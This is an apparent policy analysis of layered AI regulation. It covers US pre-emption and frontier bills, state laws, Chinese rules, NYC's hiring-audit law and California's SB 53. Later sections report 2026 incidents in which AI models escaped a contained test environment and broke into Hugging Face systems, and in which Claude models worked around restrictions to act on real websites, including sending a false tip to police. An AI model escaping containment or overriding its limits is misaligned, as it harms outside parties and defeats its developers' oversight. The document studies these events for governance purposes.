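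Colorado has weakened its rules on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock calls the Act that replaces the state's 2024 law less onerous and more business-friendly. The new Act takes effect in January 2027, a year after California's law on catastrophic risk.

### The Great American AI Act

Under pre-emption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress came close to pre-empting most state AI laws in 2025 without putting much in their place, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan from a budget bill.

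Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. Under the draft, Congress would regulate frontier developers. In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people deploy and use AI.

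Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the federal requirements that the draft would introduce in exchange for preempting state laws for three years. Large frontier developers would publish safety frameworks and hire private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to review them twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would license the auditors. Breaking the rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

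According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, whose duties would largely reappear in federal law, and would pre-empt AB 2013 and part of SB 942. Small developers would no longer have to describe their training data, and voluntary standards would replace the compulsory marks on AI-generated media. Roll Call points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between the two groups, so the state rules in both would lose their force.

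#### Where development ends

The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Bullock thinks this would pre-empt far more than the sponsors suggest. His argument runs as follows:

1. "Specifically regulating" is narrower than "relating to", the phrase in some other federal laws, but broader than "expressly regulates", which would catch only laws that name AI development.
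2. Courts that have interpreted comparable phrases looked at what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.
3. A state law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they train a model would therefore probably fall, even if it claims to regulate deployment.

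On this reading, the draft would almost certainly pre-empt Colorado's new Act and parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office says that general laws on such material, civil rights and consumer privacy would survive. But the Texas ban applies specifically to AI, so it may not count as a general law.

Chatbot laws are harder to classify. DLA Piper's *US Federal* expects laws on companion chatbots to survive because they apply after deployment. Bullock is less sure, since an operator may have to retrain the model to meet some of their requirements. A duty to display a crisis hotline would probably survive, but a duty to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm might not, although it does more to prevent injury.

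#### What the division would do to each kind of harm

In case A, bias can enter while the vendor trains the model further on old hiring decisions, which the draft counts as development. A state could still require the employer to count how many women it shortlists, but a requirement that the vendor check its records before training would probably be invalid. A ban on selling tools that fail a bias test might also be invalid, for the same reason the meat ban was. The federal half of the draft has no bias rules. The rejected women could still sue under discrimination law, but nobody would have to look for the bias at the stage when it is easiest to fix.

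The draft does address some other present harms. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI and require employers to disclose when AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff. These provisions cover the use of AI and put no duties on the companies that make it.

Frontier developers in case B would face stronger rules than they do now. The audits would cover internal use, and Bullock thinks CAISI's power to write detailed rules could make the audits far more rigorous than the Illinois version. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current budget of $15 million. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules even if the administration in Washington were passive.

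But *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would end both the audit section and pre-emption after three years. A developer would have up to a year to hire its first auditor and would then need an audit every six months, so it might go through only four or five audits before the section expired.

The auditors would also be immune from nearly every lawsuit over a catastrophe caused by a model they had approved. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Presumably few firms would take the work without this immunity, because one disaster could bankrupt any auditor. But it also removes the threat of lawsuits, which Bullock thinks would restrain lenient auditors in Illinois. CAISI could still revoke a bad auditor's licence, so audit quality would depend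 on how well CAISI supervised the auditors.

Bullock finds two other weaknesses. It's unclear what would happen if a developer ignored an auditor's recommended corrections. The draft also protects only whistleblowers who report a violation of federal law, so it would not protect an engineer who reported that a legal experiment could let a model escape.

He concludes that the draft contains the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed by then but would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the pre-emption. His main worry is that pre-emption would block laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as models become more dangerous. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, objected instead to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime" and to the risk to trade secrets.

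### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft's frontier rules with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties, the higher ones depending on a company's AI spending as well as its revenue.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk would cover the gang in case B because it includes a model that helps someone develop or release a cyber weapon, if that help isn't otherwise publicly available. SB 53's definition seems to miss the gang. The bill keeps California's requirement that the damage come from a single incident, which the June draft had dropped.

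The July bill would also require a private auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

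Pre-emption was also narrower. States could not have imposed new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, but could still have regulated the use of AI and protected minors. That would have preserved most of California's rules on present harms. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the remaining pre-emption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

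### Three bills in December

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, though in different ways.

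| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
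| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Rules on hiring bias or companion chatbots | No | No | No |

In the summer, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte had a bipartisan bill that overrode some state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves those laws alone but has no Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan has said they are still talking. This suggests that the concession on state law may have lost the bill Republican support.

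#### Private or government testers

Trahan's office argues that private auditors are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the laboratories. The July bill at least addressed the risk that auditors might get too close to the companies, by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on their independence. Government evaluators don't depend on a developer for their income, but agencies must compete with the companies they test to hire them. Pay would probably determine whether the SAFE AI Act's embedded teams could do the job.

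In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had favoured a similar arrangement, calling truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. His MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, relies on private verifiers and adds a licence. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach.

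A licence required before release may come too late for a model that escapes during development. The SAFE AI Act would address more of that risk by requiring tests before a developer deploys a model internally.

It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues say CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Few other proposals target the pace of development rather than individual models.

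The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028.

#### Liability and present harms

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It is the only one of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe as adding such liability. In case B, a hospital that lost power might be able to sue the developer if the model had escaped and attacked the grid on its own. The hospital might have no claim if a gang had directed the attack, because the user would then have intended the action.

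This liability could also cover some present harms, such as an AI agent's deletion of another company's files. The women in case A would have more trouble using it, because the vendor had retrained the tool that rejected them and an employer had chosen to use it. The bill covers frontier models, and the hiring tool may not be one.

The sponsors do not claim to cover everything. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. All three sponsors speak mainly of risks from the most powerful systems. Protection from biased hiring tools would therefore still depend on where an applicant lives. An applicant in a state without its own AI law could rely on ordinary discrimination law but would have no right to learn that software had ranked her.

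Democrats in Congress have also proposed new liability separately from measures on catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks.

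### Senator Blackburn's broader draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the broadest federal draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026. It combines many earlier proposals in separate titles. It would make chatbot developers take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and require online platforms to add safeguards for minors. It would also let people sue over defective AI systems, and would protect them from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness.

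The draft also covers catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers would have to manage such risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security, and the Energy Department would run a programme to evaluate advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. The draft therefore comes closer than the three December proposals to covering both kinds of harm in one federal law.

The draft would also pre-empt state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and much of it has little to do with either case. One title would repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Many people who want the protections for minors would fight that repeal, and it would give large technology companies another reason to oppose the whole bill. The draft addresses discrimination partly through audits for political bias, which would not find the fault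 in case A unless the auditors also compared men and women.

### Existing federal law and frontier developers

While Congress debated, federal agencies used laws that predate frontier AI. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, because of concerns about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Bullock says this amounted to an order to withdraw the model from the public. He doesn't say whether the danger justified the decision, but he calls its legal basis potentially questionable and notes that Anthropic got no due process. The hearings and time limits in the July FRONTIER Act would address the lack of due process.

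The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

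The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception is the easier basis for a case against a frontier developer. If a company publishes a promise to test every model for cyberattack skills before using it internally, and then skips the tests, it may have misled its customers. State laws that require published safety frameworks therefore give the FTC more statements to check, although a company can reduce its risk of a deception case by promising less.

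Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. An escaped model that damages another company's computers might meet that test. A dangerous experiment that harms nobody is a weaker case, even if it nearly caused harm.

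The same statute covers present harms. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children from them. The FTC can question a company about both a teenager's conversations and a model's escape, and no California office is set up to do both. But it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this part of the Act; it usually has to obtain an order first and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. It also has no power to approve a model before release.

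### China

China regulates AI through binding rules on particular services. Rules from 2022 cover recommendation algorithms, and others from 2023 cover deepfakes. The main rules on chatbots and other generative AI took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer these services to the public must use lawful training data. They must also take steps against discrimination by sex, ethnicity, age and other traits, from choosing the data to providing the service. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithms with the authorities.

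China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, divide duties among several parties, much as California's do. The company that generates a video must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn viewers, and app stores must check whether the apps they offer can label AI content. Users who post AI-generated material must declare it. These rules address fraud and deception, and also help the state control information.

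Political control also shapes the safety tests. A 2024 technical standard for generative AI services, TC260-003, lists 31 risks in five categories, which include discriminatory content and content that violates "core socialist values". Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. This may be a reasonable way to measure how often a chatbot insults women, but it is little help in assessing case B, where one successful attack in a hundred attempts can be enough.

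China's 2023 rules might not cover the hiring tool in case A, despite their broad language on discrimination. They apply to generative AI services that a company offers to the public, and the vendor sells its tool to employers. The rejected women would then have to rely on China's employment law, which forbids discrimination by sex. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that hasn't reached the public, so they would not apply to a model that escaped from a laboratory. Cybersecurity law might apply once the model broke into someone else's network.

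The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee and China's cyber-emergency centre published in September 2025, is much broader. It sorts risks into three groups. Some come from the technology itself, such as biased data and models that nobody can explain. Others come from how people use AI, such as cyberattacks and fraud. The third group covers wider effects on society, including lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots and AI that escapes human control.

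The framework matches these risks with technical and organisational measures, and gives separate advice to model developers, those who deploy and run AI systems, and users. It also suggests grading risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. This could cover both cases, because the hiring tool would score high on setting and scale, and the frontier model would score high on intelligence while still in the laboratory.

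But the framework is guidance, so a Chinese developer could ignore its advice on loss of control without breaking the law, though it could not legally leave the labels off its videos.

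## Judging whether the layers work

Layers protect people much less when they fail in the same cases, and some simple arithmetic shows how much less.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose three layers stand between an attempt and the harm. One misses 10% of attempts, another misses 20% and the last misses 30%. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through all three is

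0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a shared cause defeats every layer at once, and that the layers fail independently in the other 95%. The share becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0557, or about 5.6%.

More than nine times as many attempts now succeed, but someone inspecting each layer separately might notice little change. The best layer's miss rate would rise only from 10% to 14.5%, and the worst layer's from 30% to 33.5%.

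| Arrangement | Share that gets through | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.6% | 60 |
| The same layers with a 5% shared cause | 5.6% | 557 |
| Shared cause, plus a fourth layer that misses 10% | 5.1% | 506 |
| Three layers, with the shared cause cut to 2.5% | 3.1% | 309 |

Adding a fourth layer barely helps, because the shared cause of failure defeats it too. Halving the likelihood of that cause helps far more and may cost less than a new set of duties.

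Suppose the 10,000 attempts are scam calls that use cloned voices. With the shared cause, 557 people lose money instead of 60. But 500 of those cases have the same cause, so investigators who compare the cases should notice it. Once somebody removes it, only about 60 of the next 10,000 calls should succeed. Trial and error works here, although only after the early victims have lost money. It also depends on somebody counting the successful attempts, which may never happen in case A, the biased hiring tool.

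For a single attempted catastrophe, the same figures give a chance of success of about 1 in 167 without the shared cause and 1 in 18 with it. If the attempt succeeds, the damage may be impossible to undo, and officials may have no chance to apply what they learned. If it fails, they learn very little, because a regime with the hidden flaw would block 94.4% of attempts and one without it 99.4%. The flawed regime would still block ten attempts in a row 56% of the time.

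Officials therefore have to find shared causes before anyone tries to cause a catastrophe. They can run drills, study near misses, and look at smaller harms that pass through the same layers. If a developer's monitoring misses thousands of scammers, it might also miss the gang in case B, the cyberattack on a power grid.

### Where shared failures come from

Several layers may rely on the same test results, reported by a developer about its own model. In case B, suppose the developer tests whether its model can attack networks, wrongly concludes that it can't, and no one else tests it. The regulator then asks for no extra safeguards, the cloud supplier sees no reason to watch the account, and the maker of a coding assistant lets the model operate a customer's server.

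The same auditor can also work at several layers. In case A, one firm might audit the general-purpose model, the vendor's hiring tool and the employer's use of it. If the firm's method covers only applicants who reach the final ranking, all three audits will miss the women whom the tool removed earlier, and so would audits by three different firms using the same method.

Finally, everyone checking a system may lack the same information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) examines New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. The law's rules largely leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the same law, adds that employers and their auditors typically can't see the vendor's training data or how its software works.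 A second auditor with no better access would probably miss the same faults.

An assessor can look for these problems by listing the layers and noting who produced the evidence for each. Layers that rely on evidence from the same source should count as one until someone has checked that source independently.

### Kolt's case for varied tools

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that governments should treat AI regulation like an investment portfolio, choosing tools that are unlikely to fail together. He reasons that the potential harm is too great to rely on one institution to prevent it, and that its causes arise at different stages and from different actors.

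His examples start at the top of the supply chain, where chip makers and cloud companies could vet their customers. Taxes or subsidies could push developers to spend more on safety, and developers could offer limited access to a model instead of publishing it in full. He also points out that a database existed for incidents involving AI systems in use, but not for incidents during research and development. That gap looks more serious after the events of 2026.

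Kolt also wants a variety of regulators. He cites the economist Jón Daníelsson, who warns that a single financial regulator comes to prefer uniformity and to share the interests of established firms. Kolt finds one proposal compelling, a "regulatory market" in which private auditors compete for AI companies' business while meeting goals the government sets.

A regulatory market could undermine the rest of the portfolio. If auditors compete on leniency, as Bullock fears they will in Illinois, they may all err in the same direction. The market adds real variety only if someone other than the developer assigns the auditors, or if a regulator repeats a sample of their work. Adding regulators can also create more gaps and conflicting orders.

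Kolt's call for regulation that can keep up as AI spreads has a similar tension. He doubts that human supervision can grow fast enough, and wants governments to invest in automated auditing. Automated auditing is probably unavoidable for systems that make millions of decisions. But if the auditing software runs on the model it is supposed to check, or on a closely related one, both may miss the same problems.

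His most useful suggestion for an assessor is to experiment. A government could pay members of the public to find faults in high-risk systems, offer randomly chosen groups different rewards, and see which reward produces the best reports. It could then plant faults in some systems and see whether anybody finds them.

Planted faults can also reveal whether layers fail for a shared reason. Suppose inspectors plant 200 faults, and one layer misses 10% of them while another misses 20%. If the layers fail independently, about four faults should get past both. If 14 do, the failures probably have a common cause. In case A, the planted faults could be pairs of fictitious applications. In case B, they could be simulated escapes inside a sealed network. This method can't test the layers against faults that no inspector has imagined, so the true miss rate may be higher.

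### Who complied with New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides some of the best evidence on whether companies obey a layered AI rule. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

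For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers that autumn. They searched the websites of 391 employers, and the employers' profiles on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed.

They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

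The study found no audit for 95% of employers, but it can't show how many of them broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer without an audit might use no such software, might have decided that its software is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

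The sample also consisted mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The law was four months old at the time.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. Their main measure was the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool shortlists 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American employers commonly treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below that figure. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

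Employers have a financial reason not to publish a bad audit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit with a low ratio could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. The law requires employers only to publish the ratio. It doesn't forbid a low one or require anybody to correct it, so an employer with a biased tool can be worse off publishing its audit than withholding it.

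#### The official review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the system "ineffective" and that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

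The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. If all 17 are real, the department's review missed about 94% of them, a much larger share than any layer misses in the invented example.

Those 32 companies had all published audits already, and neither review covers the employers that published nothing, which may have the worst tools. Every layer of the law depends on the employer deciding that its tool is covered. If the employer decides otherwise, there is no audit, no notice to prompt a complaint, and nothing for the city to review. The layers can therefore all fail for the same reason, and better reviewers alone wouldn't prevent that.

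The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, so such evidence would be hard to come by. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells advice on bias audits and benefits from stricter enforcement, though their figures for the 32 companies match DLA Piper's.)

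None of this shows whether the law has reduced discrimination. To find out, somebody would need the shortlisting rates of employers with and without audits, before and after July 2023. A simple amendment would help by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a covered tool. A false declaration would then be a violation that the city could prove.

### The first year of California's SB 53

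Under California's law on frontier models, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government gets powers to check. This is supposed to ease what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls an evidence dilemma, which is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma about acting too early or too late.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is to assign each model a tier from one to three for each risk, with different safeguards at higher tiers. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess the same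 four risks, so a commitment that satisfies the EU code may now be enforceable in California.

#### The alleged breaches

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the documents accompanying these releases contained no tiers for any of the four risks.

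OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. Under that policy it rated Astra "critical", the highest cyber rating, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously.

This is a fair answer on cyberattacks, since the public did get a frank warning. It is weaker on loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for that risk. OpenAI may have done the missing assessments without publishing them, but then nobody outside the company could confirm that it had kept its promise, and the law is meant to make that possible.

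McGuireWoods (2025) cites a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. At that rate, three violations would cost a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue $3 million, or 0.06% of a year's sales. The threat to its reputation probably matters more than the fine.

#### Incident reports and enforcement

The public knows almost nothing about incident reports under SB 53. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* notes that they are exempt from public-records requests. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. If only a few incidents qualify each year, other developers won't learn much from anonymous totals.

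There may be few reportable incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The statute has a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. This kind doesn't require an injury, but the deception must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

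When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said the event did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. He has a point about reporting, because SB 1047 would have covered incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own, even if nobody had been hurt.

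California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office says it is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quotes him as "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation may matter even if the reporting duty never applied, because an event that a developer doesn't have to report can still reveal that it ignored its own framework. No penalty appears to have followed yet.

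Although OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), it said in August that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that by December, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California lawmakers wanted to review it.

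Ziosi and the report's other writers want California to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to build up the organisations that can evaluate models. Few people can do this work, as the writers' own careers illustrate. Since contributing, one has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, while an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they may also leave the company, its evaluators and the state relying on people with the same training and assumptions.

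### What happened in the 2026 incidents

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026. Its models had reached the internet from a contained test environment and then broken into Hugging Face's systems. No customer was involved. The attorney general's subpoena covers more than this intrusion, since his office refers to "incidents" resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models.

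On 9 October, Anthropic published its own account of a different set of events, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During evaluations and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

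Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one of these events, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so duties that apply only to the most capable models might not have covered it.

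The disclosures came from the companies that had caused the problems. Signatories of the September letter to the Senate complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. ARI's text of the letter also refers to "multiple whistleblower accounts". Nobody outside the companies can say how many similar incidents remain undisclosed.

#### Which layer should have caught them

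| Layer | Hugging Face intrusion | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the model's access | Failed, because the models got out | Failed, because the model could act on a live website |
| The developer's monitoring | Did not stop the models in time | Detection and reporting took about two months |
| Defences of the organisation affected | Failed in part | Worked, because the tip went to spam |
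| Duty to report to the state | Did not apply, according to California | Probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt |

The limits on access should have stopped both. The developer controls the test environment, knows what it is testing, and can easily disconnect the model. A bank or a police department can't be expected to prepare for an experiment it has never heard of. Developers should also treat an instruction to a model as a weak limit. If several safeguards depend on the model obeying its restrictions, they can all fail when it disobeys, and Anthropic's account suggests that this risk is real. Isolating the network from the outside world is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's obedience.

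Monitoring should have limited the damage. Nobody noticed the false tip to the police for weeks, perhaps because it was one small event among a huge number of automated actions. But an alarm for any action on a government website during a test would have been easy to set up, and it would rarely have gone off by mistake if such actions were never supposed to happen.

Neither a test before release nor a rule on how customers use AI would have caught these events, because they arose inside the companies. A reporting duty could at least have warned other developers, but only if the threshold for reporting were lower. A law could require a report within, say, 72 hours whenever a model acts on an outside system without permission, even if nobody is hurt. Developers would send some trivial reports, so the receiving office would need staff to sort them.

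#### Whether these are still future risks

This type of event has already happened. Ziosi and colleagues describe formerly hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns". Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, expects more incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion and notes that they often cross borders. The European Commission is already questioning both companies about their incidents.

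Neither incident killed anybody or came near California's figure of $1 billion in damage. Nobody can conclude from the false tip, which did no harm, whether a model will soon attack a power grid. In both incidents, the models failed to stay within their limits, and the damage depended on what they could do and what they happened to reach. A catastrophe remains possible because a more capable model with the same fault could do much more damage.

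These events therefore belong in both categories. Hugging Face suffered a present harm, and under ordinary principles it should be able to recover its losses from whoever was careless. The same intrusion is also a near miss for case B. If regulators treat it only as a cybersecurity incident, they will compensate the victim but ignore the warning. Rules that apply only after 50 deaths will address neither the loss nor the warning. Sending one report to one office, with copies to the agencies responsible for each kind of harm, would avoid this.

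### A checklist for assessing a regime

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a country's AI policy on 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and economic and social benefits. An evaluator first lists the official documents in force on a chosen date, then scores each item under the criteria from 1 to 5 and cites the provision that supports the score. A 1 means that a defined search found nothing, a 2 means a vague mention, and a 5 means a fully specified duty. If there is too little evidence to tell whether a provision exists, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1.

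The total is an average in which each category counts for 20%. Prabhakar and colleagues weighted the categories equally to keep the method transparent, and they do not claim that all the categories matter equally. They advise readers to start with the category scores. The total can obscure a low score, since a country with a 5 in four categories and a 1 in safety would still average 4.2.

They built the framework from existing research, governance frameworks and the policies of eight jurisdictions, and have yet to test whether different evaluators would agree. Their worked example covers only legal force. The EU and South Korea each get a 5 because their AI laws are binding, while Singapore gets a 2 because the framework they examined is voluntary. These scores reflect the written rules, not their enforcement. If the method covered city laws, Local Law 144 would presumably also get a 5, although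 its enforcement was "ineffective".

The checklist below uses some of their criteria and adds questions about enforcement and shared failures. An assessor should answer each question twice, once for present harms and once for catastrophic risks, and write "unknown" where nobody has the evidence.

1. Who has a binding duty at each stage, and when does it begin? Include internal testing and later modification.
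2. Who decides whether the duty applies? If the company decides, it should have to declare its decision to the regulator.
3. Who produced the evidence behind each layer? Count layers that rely on the same test, auditor or missing record as one.
4. Can the regulator find violations? Have an independent reviewer repeat a sample of its checks, and plant some faults.
5. What must a company do after a bad result? Publication alone may encourage it to hide the next one.
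6. Which near misses must it report, how soon, and to whom? The duty should not depend on an injury.
7. Can a person who has been harmed find out that AI was involved, and get a remedy?
8. What has changed since the duties began? Look for measured results, such as shortlisting rates for men and women, or the time a developer takes to detect an escape.
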